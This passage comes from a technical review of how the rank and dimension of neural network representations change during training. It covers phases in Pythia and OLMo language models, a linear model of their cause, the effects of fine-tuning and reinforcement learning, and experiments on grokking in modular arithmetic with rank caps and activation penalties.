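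In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose while the representation rank was growing. It peaked near the end of that phase, then levelled off or declined slightly. Li and colleagues call this correlation "distributional memorization". A model that had learned regularities in short phrases would also score highly, so the term does not mean what memorization means in work on grokking, where a network stores separate answers.

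Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved during both growth and contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the phrase correlation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short phrases during growth and, during contraction, the longer-range dependencies that TriviaQA requires.

Part of this contrast may come from the format of the tests. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, but a written answer usually counts only if all of it is right. If the probability of each token in a four-token answer rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of the whole answer rises from under 1% to 66%, with most of the increase at the end. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly even when the model's predictions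 improve steadily.

In six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with representation rank across checkpoints, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. All the p-values were below 0.003, but they were computed as if the checkpoints were independent, when each one continues from the last. Two quantities that both drift during training can correlate strongly without any direct connection. SciQ accuracy also improved while the rank was growing, so higher accuracy did not always come with a lower rank.

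Li and colleagues also removed directions from the representations and measured SciQ accuracy again. The table shows the results for three of their six models. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
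| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

They conclude that the models need the whole spectrum, which supports using measures that include all of it. But the result also makes the contraction harder to interpret, because variance then concentrates in the leading directions, and the models answer these questions about as well without those directions.

Suppose 1,000 directions have equal variance and the variance of ten of them grows a hundredfold. The representation rank falls from 1,000 to 197, although the other 990 directions have not changed. If SciQ accuracy depends only on those 990, it stays the same despite the fall in rank.

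The comparison is also uneven, because one condition removes 50 directions and the other removes all but 50. Keeping 50 directions from further down the spectrum instead would show whether the leading 50 are less useful than others or just too few. Repeating the test before and after the rank starts to fall would show whether the models come to rely on different directions.

### A linear model with three phases

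Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the phases in a much simpler model. It turns an input x into a feature vector θx, multiplies that vector by a second matrix W to get one score per class, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a language model, the classes would be the tokens in the vocabulary. The inputs are mutually perpendicular, so the features of one example can change without directly changing those of another.

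Let F be the matrix of features, with one row per example, and let W have one column per class. Let A hold the predicted probabilities, minus 1 in the position of each correct class. If t absorbs the learning rate, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with very small steps gives

dF/dt = −AWᵀ and dW/dt = −FᵀA

Each matrix's rate of change depends on the other matrix, as in the two-layer linear network discussed earlier. If FᵀF = WWᵀ at the start, this equality persists, so F and W share their singular values and their directions in feature space. Each singular value then follows

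dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ, with gᵢ = −uᵢᵀAvᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors over examples and classes. The factor gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors line up with that direction. At the start, its size depends on the number of examples in the most common class, and the model learns common classes before rare ones.

In their simulation, the common classes separated first, and F and W aligned. The features then spread out as predictions for the common classes became more confident, and the effective rank rose. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The model had too few dimensions to give them their own directions, so it reused existing ones. The largest singular value grew faster than the second, and the effective rank fell.

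The contraction occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the effective rank kept rising after the initial phase. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, it rose quickly and levelled off, whether or not the classes were equally common.

More precisely, the second condition requires at least two fewer dimensions than classes. The version without a bottleneck had three dimensions for four classes. Three are enough because adding the same number to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only three differences between scores matter. Language models easily meet this condition, since their vocabularies are many times larger than their width.

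The effective rank contracts only if the remaining errors line up better with the dominant direction than with the others. If every gᵢ were equal, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay constant. The simulation shows the errors lining up this way, but the theorems do not prove that they must. The simulated features also appear to have only two dimensions, so their effective rank can vary only between 1 and 2. The model gives a plausible mechanism for the phases, but testing it would require training language models with either the skewed token frequencies or the bottleneck removed, because ordinary language models have both.

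### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. Li and colleagues studied this further training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the other.

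The representation rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train some vision models, which also increase the rank of representations. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in gradients, although the two studies measured different matrices in different models.

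Each direction of change seemed to have a drawback. Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints were better at predicting held-out Anthropic-HH dialogues, but their predictions on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, stopped improving or became slightly worse.

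Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two versions' answers on AlpacaEval, a test for chat models. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. They conclude that longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

This experiment does not show that the rise in rank during fine-tuning caused the harm, because it varied the length of pretraining and used a different model from the one whose rank rose. It also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show whether DPO causes harm. Li and colleagues add that the base model's rank increased with pretraining in this experiment, although contraction should reduce it. The checkpoints may have come from a period of renewed growth.

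The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu itself, which was tested on problems from a mathematics competition. Performance was measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its predecessor on pass@16 but lower on pass@256.

For example, a model that solves every problem with a probability of 1% per attempt has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. Reinforcement learning may have moved Tülu from the first pattern towards the second, making it more reliable on some problems and less likely to find an unusual solution to others. A narrower range of answers could plausibly accompany a lower representation rank, but Li and colleagues did not change the rank while keeping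 the training method fixed.

### Warm-up, later cycles and a second measurement

The initial collapse coincided with learning-rate warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero at the start of training. It isn't possible to tell from the released models how much of the collapse the warm-up caused. The linear model's equations have a constant learning rate, so a similar initial phase may be possible without warm-up, but testing this would require training the same language model with different learning-rate schedules.

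The number of phases is also uncertain. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model went through further growth and contraction. If such cycles are common, whether the rank appears to be growing or contracting at the end of training depends partly on when developers stop. Each curve also comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues could not retrain such large models with new random seeds, so they estimated error bars by repeating the measurements on different subsets of text.

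*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse and recovery across 19 training checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, measured on 96 long documents. It used the participation ratio of the covariance among tokens within the same document, whereas Li and colleagues compared the last tokens of different sequences. The collapse and recovery therefore do not depend on one way of sampling activations.

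Song and colleagues also measured how far each document's average activation lies from that of the other documents. When they plotted the two quantities together, eight finished language models occupied a small central region. Almost none of the Pythia model's deeper-layer measurements fell in this region at step 256, but the vast majority did by step 512.

But the deeper layers had also been in that region at step 0, before any training. The untrained network differed in how its activations moved across the map from layer to layer. Each layer's movement partly predicted the next layer's before the jump, but not after it. A representation rank typical of finished models therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything.

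The representation rank at the start of training also depends on the initialization. In 156 untrained networks, Song and colleagues found that small initial weights mostly led to low-dimensional activations in the deeper layers, while large ones mostly led to high-dimensional activations. The size of the initial weights may therefore partly determine whether the rank first falls or rises.

### Other orders of events

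In *Understanding Geometric Compression in Neural Network Dynamics*, Milanesio found that the representations of smaller networks trained on regression tasks first compressed and then decompressed, according to an entropy-based measure. This resembles the first two phases in language models, collapse and growth, without the final contraction.

Milanesio hypothesizes that compression ends when the network has found the best linear fit to the data, and that the later decompression may reflect generalization, as the network expands to represent more complex functions. Li and colleagues, however, associate generalization with contraction. Given these conflicting interpretations, a rise or fall in effective rank alone can't identify generalization.

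Li and Xu (2026) reported in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* that effective rank in image classifiers fell sharply after a short transient. However, they define effective rank differently from Roy and Vetterli. Before counting directions, they multiply the covariance-like matrix of each layer's features by a factor from their bound on generalization error, which depends on the size of the network's weights. They also choose the resolution of the count separately for each network.

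Their results for the input layer show how much this matters. The features there are the images themselves, which training can't compress. Yet the effective rank was 384 in a network with 20 layers and zero in one with 110, though both used the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The weights and the chosen resolution must account for the difference, and they could also produce part of the fall during training. So a fall in this measure is weak evidence that the activations themselves have become more concentrated.

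A late, abrupt fall in rank can occur even when there is almost nothing left to learn. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained a small residual network to fill in hidden symbols in random sequences of 16 symbols. The network had no attention and processed each position separately, so it could not use the surrounding symbols and could at best learn how common each symbol was.

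In sequences where each symbol had little influence on later ones, the symbols were almost equally common, and the network came close to the best possible loss within very few steps. The effective rank in the third of its six blocks still stayed near 8 until about step 8,000, then dropped to 3.4 by step 10,000. It did not drop like this with sequences whose symbols influenced each other over longer distances. Haggi-Mani and Rish interpret the collapse as the removal of directions irrelevant to the task.

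A simpler possibility is that the collapse was a side effect of changes to the weights and had no benefit for the visible symbols. The loss counted only hidden symbols, which entered the network as vectors of zeros, but the researchers measured the rank on visible ones. Because the network processed each position separately, the activations for visible symbols never affected the loss. They changed only because they passed through the same weights as the hidden ones.

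The same experiment shows how averaging can create a false collapse. For the sequences with longer-range influence, Haggi-Mani and Rish found no compression across layers when they treated each position separately. When they instead averaged the activations over each sequence, the effective rank seemed to fall 6.5-fold from the first layer to the last.

The choice of inputs matters just as much, because the same checkpoint can look mildly compressed on one kind of input and severely compressed on another. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models during training on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a pretrained language model. It reports that the first model's representation rank collapsed in nearly all of its 28 layers. In the second model, the average rank fell only moderately, and the middle layers gained rank. But when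 the second model was given text instead of time series, its rank collapsed sharply, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) looked for common patterns in 4,084 small networks, each trained on 32 examples of a linear rule. At each measurement, they recorded the lowest stable rank among all layers' activations and counted a value of 1.5 or less as a collapse.

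| Course of the stable rank | Share of networks | Share reaching a training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Collapse, then recovery | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| Low at the end, but not rank one | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| Stuck at almost exactly rank one | 27.1% | 0.9% |

Recovery from a collapse was rare but usually accompanied successful training. Success here means fitting the training examples, not generalizing from them. The categories are also too coarse to detect the phases in language models, since a stable rank that fell from 60 to 20 and rose again would count as always high.

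Most of the networks stuck at rank one started that way. In a repetition with three random seeds, all 2,846 such networks were already at rank one after a single gradient step. Residual connections made this outcome much less common. In networks with 64 layers, the collapse began on average at layer 4 without residual connections and at layer 16 with them.

A high rank was not reliably a good sign either. Gowda and Mittal found 18 deep image classifiers whose stable rank stayed high because the gradients had vanished and the networks had never trained. Another classifier reached 90% accuracy with a stable rank below 1.2, although its effective rank was above 10.

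### Local rank in classifiers

Earlier work measured dimension around each input instead of across the whole dataset. Patel and Shwartz Ziv introduced local rank, which is the rank of a layer's Jacobian averaged over the data. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the layer's values, before the nonlinear function, respond to small changes in a given input. In practice, they measure its rank by counting the singular values above a cutoff ε.

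Local rank can be much lower than representation rank. For example, a layer could map a single number t between 0 and 2π to the 100 values cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 50t. Near any input, the activations can move only along a curve, so the local rank is 1. But over the full range of t, the 100 values have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the representation rank is 100. A network could therefore reduce its local rank while its representation rank grows.

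Patel and Shwartz Ziv trained a three-layer network to map between correlated Gaussian variables and a four-layer network to classify handwritten digits. Late in training, the local rank of every layer dropped markedly in both networks. Neither network met the two conditions of Li and colleagues' linear model. The digit classifier had 200 neurons per layer for ten roughly equally common classes, and the Gaussian network was trained on squared error. Late contraction, at least by this measure, can therefore have other causes.

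In their theory, a network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights has at least one layer with limited local rank. For very deep networks, the limit approaches 2s²/ε², where s is the largest singular value of that layer's weight matrix and ε is the cutoff. This limit can be too loose to matter. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is 800, but each of their hidden layers has only 200 neurons. With a fixed cutoff, local rank can also fall simply because the network's outputs become less sensitive to all changes in the input.

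Later evidence casts doubt on the argument that networks whose representations lose rank also discard information about their inputs. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) compared around 500 models across eight architectures and found no simple linear relationship between geometric and information compression. According to the paper, a layer can carry little information about its inputs either because it clusters them tightly or because noise blurs them, and only the clustering is also geometric compression.

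## Grokking as a test of whether falling rank explains learning

Researchers rarely know what rule a network has learned, so they can't say how low the rank of its matrices should be. Modular addition is an exception because Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers perform it after grokking. Researchers can use their description to calculate how many directions the solution needs. The long delay before grokking also makes it easier to tell when the rank falls. Because the networks are small, researchers can train dozens of them, force the rank down in some, and check whether those generalize sooner.

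### The rank that modular addition needs

The transformers represent numbers as points on waves. In addition modulo 97, a wave of frequency k gives each number a two values, cos(2πka/97) and sin(2πka/97). From the values for a and b, the network can compute those for a + b and then score each possible answer c as

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97)

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

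Each frequency takes up two directions of a weight matrix, one for the cosine and one for the sine. In the one-layer transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, about four frequencies held 90% of the squared size of the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector. The embedding should therefore need about 8 of its 97 directions. When they truncated the embedding, it needed an average of 7.7 directions to keep 99% of the network's accuracy.

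This prediction depends on both the rule and the number of frequencies a network uses. Mehendale and Chopra also trained an MLP with one hidden layer, which spread its first weight matrix over about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies. The MLP receives a and b as separate inputs, so each frequency takes up four directions, and 45 frequencies would need 180 directions when the matrix has only 128. The MLP answered every held-out sum correctly, but its solution doesn't require a low rank.

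### The case that compression causes grokking

In some explanations of grokking, training keeps pushing a network towards lower rank, smaller weights or more efficient circuits until the rule replaces the memorized answers. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) looked for this pressure by measuring a network's complexity as the size of its compressed file. For each checkpoint, a program searched over ways to truncate the weight matrices and round the remaining numbers, and kept the smallest file whose weights changed the loss by less than a set tolerance.

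In transformers learning four operations modulo 113, complexity rose during memorization and fell during generalization, so it did not behave like a simple parameter count. Networks trained without regularization (weight decay or another method that discourages complicated solutions) stayed complex and never generalized. Their effective rank also stayed near the maximum, while the effective rank of the regularized networks fell.

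The complexity measure depends partly on rank, because one of its two steps is truncation. With only the other step, rounding, the measure no longer rose and then fell in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. The main tolerance was also generous, since it allowed the loss to change by 1, which is enough to lower the typical probability of the correct answer from nearly 100% to about 37%. The rise and fall still appeared at other tolerances.

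DeMoss and colleagues also penalized the entropy of the singular values directly and reported that their method causes grokking. But the same runs used weight decay and added random noise to the weights, and networks with weight decay alone grokked too. The experiment therefore can't show what the penalty contributed.

Other accounts leave the causal step open or assume it. Mehendale and Chopra summarize the three-stage account of Lei and Xu (2026) as construction followed by compression, tracked through the network's Jacobian. If the network constructs its solution first, compression is unlikely to produce it. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) supports the view that generalization coincides with compression but treats the mechanism as a hypothesis for transformers. *GrokAlign* (2025) attributes grokking to a particular alignment of the Jacobians and assumes, in part of its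 argument, that training minimizes the rank of the weights.

### The order of events

Mehendale and Chopra trained their transformer on 30% of the addition table for 25,000 steps, with a weight decay of 1.0. They defined the grokking onset as the first step with 95% accuracy on held-out sums, and 29 of 30 random seeds reached it. They tracked the effective rank of the MLP block's input matrix most closely.

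All 29 networks memorized their training data within 250 steps, but grokking began between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank first dropped to about 60% of its starting value as weight decay removed the random initial weights. After a plateau it dropped again, most steeply about 900 steps after grokking began. The time of this steepest drop and the time grokking began had a correlation of 0.99. If memorization had triggered the second drop after a fixed delay, the drop would have come at about the same step in every network. As a fresh test, Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of the networks only after settling on the measure, and found nearly the same lag.

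However, an onset at 95% accuracy is close to the end of the transition. The second fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when accuracy averaged 34%, and in 25 of the 29 networks it began before accuracy reached 50%, so compression and generalization overlapped. About 63% of the second fall came after the onset, but if the loss of the initial weights counts as compression, only 32% of the total fall did.

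The order of compression and grokking also varies with architecture and task. On modular multiplication, Truong found that 87% of the compression came before grokking in a transformer without LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. The share was 25% in the same transformer with LayerNorm and 66% in an MLP. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the features largely followed the trend of grokking as the position of LayerNorm changed.

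*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measured a different spectrum, that of the path the weights take during training. The path spread out from its main direction before networks grokked modular arithmetic or learned to track nested parentheses. In SCAN, a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions, the path spread out only after the networks had learned the task.

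### Networks that memorize without generalizing

Training time alone could lower the rank, so Mehendale and Chopra compared the networks that grokked with seven that memorized and never reached the onset. Between step 4,000 and the end, the effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in the others.

They also compared networks at the same step, counting the directions that accounted for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. At step 12,500, the twenty networks that had already grokked averaged 32 directions. The nine that would grok later averaged 72, and the one that never did had 86. At step 5,000, before any of them had grokked, the two groups had almost the same number. This is good evidence that rank fell when the networks generalized, rather than simply falling as training went on.

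Only one of the seven comparison networks had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked. The other six had a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 and may just have needed more time to grok. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derived a grokking delay that is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. In their theory, decay keeps the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the remaining error strengthens the features that the rule depends on. They found the predicted scaling in an MLP and a transformer, although they note that linear models with fixed features show it too.

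If the same scaling held for Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, networks with a decay of 0.3 would grok around step 40,000, and those with 0.1 around step 120,000. Mehendale and Chopra stopped training at step 25,000, so the six networks may not have grokked yet. They still show that memorization alone does not produce the large fall in rank.

Mehendale and Chopra used random labels as a control for the MLP. Its effective rank fell by 10.5% when it grokked and by 1.1% when the labels were random. However, the random-label networks got only 84% of their training labels right by the end, so they differed from the others in how well they fitted their data as well as in whether there was a rule to find. In all 45 runs on three real tasks, the fall in rank began after the onset, on average more than 6,000 steps later.

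### Forcing the rank down

If compression drives grokking, removing the surplus directions in advance should make grokking happen sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing one weight matrix of the transformer as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. This keeps the matrix's rank at or below r throughout training.

Replacing a single matrix with the product AB changes more than the rank, because gradient descent and weight decay act differently on two multiplied matrices than on one. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared each rank cap with a factorized control, which has the same form AB but an r of 128, large enough to leave the rank unrestricted.

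| Matrix | Cap r | Networks that grokked | Mean onset (steps) | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, unfactorized | none | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100.0% |
| MLP input | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
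| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100.0% |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | none | 11.9% |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | none | 13.7% |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. Yet none of them reliably sped up grokking, and 15 of the 20 networks with a capped embedding never grokked. The few earlier onsets in the table are averages over only the networks that grokked. Chance also affects the results, since each row has only five seeds, and this may be why an embedding cap of 24 did better than one of 32.

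The restricted matrix ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12 under every cap, and so did the factorized control. A cap of 32 therefore removes directions that the finished network would hardly have used, but those directions still seem to help the network find its solution.

The MLP comparison would be misleading without the factorized control. Factorizing the MLP's first matrix at full rank moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Capping the rank at 32 put the onset at step 4,133, a third of the steps the ordinary MLP took but two and a half times as many as the control took. The full-rank control also grokked while its effective rank was high. The rank dipped to 77 around step 333, rose to 106 by the onset and fell only afterwards.

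Mehendale and Chopra also tried a softer restriction, a nuclear-norm penalty on the unfactorized MLP. It lowered the effective rank before the onset to about 79, compared with 116 without the penalty, and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to 16,200. Penalties at least three times as strong prevented learning.

These results count against the idea that low rank is enough to make a network learn the rule. But all of the restrictions began at initialization, so the results do not show whether pressure toward low rank after memorization would help.

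### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

A low effective rank describes the matrix, but the network's answers might still depend on small singular values. Mehendale and Chopra therefore truncated each matrix and counted how many top directions the network needed. One count requires the truncated network to keep 99% of its accuracy. The other requires its outputs to stay within 10% of the originals, or

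‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f contains the outputs for all the held-out sums and f_k contains the outputs after truncation to k directions.

In the transformer, the two counts agree at the end of training, at roughly 8 to 13 directions for each of the four main matrices. At 3,000 steps before the onset, the output count was between 27 and 53 per matrix, and by the onset it had fallen to between 11 and 17. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing "subspace crystallization". The remaining directions carry the solution. Keeping only the top 13 directions of the MLP input matrix preserved 99.8% of the accuracy, while keeping 13 random directions preserved about 12%.

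They also measured when the rule formed and when the memorized answers disappeared, by keeping or removing the main frequencies in the network's outputs.

| Event in the transformer | Mean steps relative to the onset |
|---|---|
| Loss using only the main frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 |
| Second fall in the effective rank of the MLP input matrix begins | −1,888 |
| Loss without the main frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 |
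| Output count for the MLP input matrix is halfway down | −862 |
| Accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank of the MLP input matrix falls fastest | +905 |

The network had learned much of the rule before it lost its memorized answers, and its outputs stopped depending on the surplus directions before those directions disappeared from the weights. Weight decay may explain the second delay, because it takes about 700 steps to halve the weights along a direction that no longer receives a gradient.

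The counts disagree in the MLP. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the accuracy count for the first matrix fell from about 110 directions to 65, which looks like the same narrowing. But the output count was 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. Instead, the margin, which is the gap between the output for the correct answer and the highest output for a wrong one, grew from about 0.1 to 0.47.

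If the correct answer has an output of 0.55 and the best wrong answer has 0.45, a truncation that lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 makes the model choose the wrong answer. If the outputs were 0.60 and 0.13, the same changes would leave 0.50 and 0.23, and the model would still choose the correct answer. A larger margin therefore lets researchers delete more directions without losing accuracy, even if the outputs depend on those directions as much as before.

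The MLP's loss helps explain why its output count stayed high. Mehendale and Chopra trained it on squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. This target contains all 48 frequencies in equal amounts, so removing even one from a perfect match changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is more than the count allows. The high count therefore reflects the choice of loss and is a poor measure of how simple the rule is.

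With cross-entropy, which mainly requires the correct output to be the largest, the MLP's output count did fall. At the higher of the two learning rates at which the MLP grokked reliably, the count was still about 120 just after the onset and reached 70 only at the end. Raising the weight decay tenfold made the network generalize much sooner, with the onset moving from step 10,100 to step 2,300, but it compressed less, ending with an output count of 118.

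### A late fall set by the optimizer

The effective rank of the MLP trained on squared error fell late, mostly after step 19,000, when accuracy had long been perfect. Mehendale and Chopra traced this to AdamW, which updates each weight in proportion to

m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normally √v is much larger than ε, so the division makes the step roughly independent of the gradient's size. Once the MLP had fitted its data, √v fell below the ε of 10⁻⁸ for at least 87% of the weights. AdamW then behaved like plain gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000.

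The correct outputs were still only about 0.6, so larger weights would reduce the error further. At this high rate, the leading directions grew and the largest singular value doubled, while the smallest 63 directions stayed roughly the same size. To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra continued training three networks from step 20,000, where the effective rank was 115.1, and changed the optimizer.

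| Effective learning rate | Final effective rank, AdamW | Final effective rank, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117.8 | 117.8 |
| 10,000 | 114.8 | 114.6 |
| 100,000 | 104.8 | 108.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 94.7 | training diverged |

For AdamW, the last rate is an upper limit. Accuracy stayed at 100% in every run that did not diverge, so the same learned rule could accompany a small rise in effective rank or a fall of almost a fifth. Weight decay had the opposite effect to the one it had on attention matrices, because it limited the growth of the leading directions. Effective rank fell by 15% with no decay and by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1, although all of these networks grokked at nearly the same time. This near-constant timing limits how widely the delay formula of Pracher and colleagues applies.

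This weakens the random-label control. A network that still gets 16% of its labels wrong probably has larger gradients, so AdamW may never reach the same regime.

During the late fall, the accuracy count rose from 65 to 89 directions. The reason is the MLP's nonlinear function, which squares its input. If a hidden neuron receives h from the top directions and g from the rest, removing the rest changes its output by

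(h + g)² − h² = 2hg + g²

2hg grows as the top directions grow, even if g stays the same. Truncating to the top 65 directions kept 99% of the accuracy at step 20,000 but only 58% at step 100,000. The small directions had become more important to the answers because the spectrum was more concentrated.

Truong observed a comparable late change in another small MLP. It grokked when the rank of its embedding was about 22, and the rank stayed there for a while. Then the size of the weights doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4.

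### Changing the activations to speed up grokking

A study from July 2026 seems to contradict the rank caps. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalized high-dimensional activations and found that networks grokked up to 52 times as fast. For each hidden layer, the penalty is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues beyond the first d:

μ_(d+1) + μ_(d+2) + …

Kazanskii usually switched it on at step 2,000 in MLPs and step 1,000 in transformers, then raised it gradually to full strength.

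With the penalty, the average time to grok modular addition fell from 362,000 steps to 6,900 in an MLP with 128 neurons per hidden layer. The best settings for modular division gave a 39-fold improvement. Two narrower MLPs never grokked within 500,000 steps without the penalty and always did with it. When Kazanskii delayed the penalty until step 16,000, the networks grokked at step 25,500 on average. Most networks without the penalty needed hundreds of thousands of steps, so the penalty clearly caused the improvement.

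Much of the improvement is due to the baseline's low weight decay of 0.1. When Kazanskii raised the decay to 1.0 without any penalty, the MLP grokked after 27,200 steps on average. This is 13 times as fast as the baseline, close to the tenfold change that Pracher and colleagues' scaling would predict, and it leaves a factor of about four to attribute to the penalty. The typical gain may be even smaller, because the five runs had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps. Four runs of about 7,600 steps and one of about 106,000 would produce the same mean and standard deviation, in which case the penalty would have improved reliability much more than speed.

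The gains were smaller in transformers, between 1.5-fold and twofold at the best settings. On modular addition, the effect reversed when Kazanskii widened the transformer and kept the target at 4 dimensions. At a width of 128, all five networks trained without the penalty grokked, but only one of the five trained with it did. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer had the same width, and tight caps on its embedding also prevented grokking.

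Whether lower dimension itself helped is less clear. In the MLP, target dimensions of 16 and 64 both led to grokking after about 7,000 steps, while targets of 8 or less took more than twice as long. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations. Halving them all cuts every eigenvalue, and so the penalty, to a quarter, but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. LayerNorm makes it harder for the network to shrink the activations, but they can also lower the penalty by moving closer together around a shared mean. Kazanskii found that the distance between neighbouring activations dropped sharply as soon as the penalty began. The experiments had no control that put equal pressure on total variance without favoring a few directions.

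*The Geometric Origin of Grokking* also presents a penalty as a way to speed up generalization, but this one pushes representations apart, which is apparently the opposite aim. Faster grokking under a geometric penalty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network benefited from having fewer dimensions.

Kazanskii also reports that the participation ratio of the activations always collapsed before grokking. In the untreated MLPs that grokked, the ratio in the deepest layer first fell below half its initial value after about 19,000 steps, and grokking followed some 264,000 steps later. Low dimension by this definition was clearly not enough to make the networks learn the rule soon. In the treated networks, the collapse came a few thousand steps before grokking, but the penalty had forced the collapse.

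### What the two interventions say about cause

| | Mehendale and Chopra's caps | Kazanskii's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The rank of one weight matrix | The activations of every hidden layer |
| How strictly | The rank can't exceed r | Variance outside the top d directions raises the loss |
| When it starts | At initialization | Usually at step 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Comparison | The same factorized matrix without a cap | The same network without the penalty |
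| Effect on grokking | None, a delay or failure | Faster in MLPs and, at the best settings, in transformers; slower or absent on addition in wider transformers with the target kept at 4 |

Both results can be right. A network can have low-dimensional activations while its weights keep a high rank, and Kazanskii did not measure the effective rank of the weights. The studies also define the timing of grokking differently. Kazanskii's criterion is almost perfect accuracy over 100 consecutive steps, so a collapse late in the transition would come before grokking by this definition but after its onset as Mehendale and Chopra define it.

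The evidence against a causal role for weight rank is fairly strong. Imposing low rank from the start did not reliably help, and the MLP learned the rule with almost no fall in the effective rank of its first matrix. A fall in rank is therefore not sufficient for learning the rule, and not necessary in every architecture. In the transformer, rank does fall steeply with grokking, but this looks more like weight decay removing directions that the rule has made redundant. The fall could still contribute to the last part of the transition, because it begins before accuracy is high.

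The question is still open for the dimension of activations. Kazanskii showed that a penalty on activations can cause earlier generalization but did not isolate dimension as the reason. Timing may explain part of the difference from the caps, since Kazanskii's penalty worked less well on addition when it started at step 500 than at step 2,000. A direct test would start both kinds of restriction after memorization in the same network, and would also compare the activation penalty with one that shrinks all directions equally. If the second penalty worked equally well, the size of the activations would explain the speed-up better than their dimension.

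## What else can produce a rise, a fall or a knee

Outside simple tasks such as modular addition, researchers usually have only the curve to judge whether a model has learned a rule. But the same shape can come from how they sample and plot the measurements, or from weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer or a few extreme activations during training.

### Finding a knee

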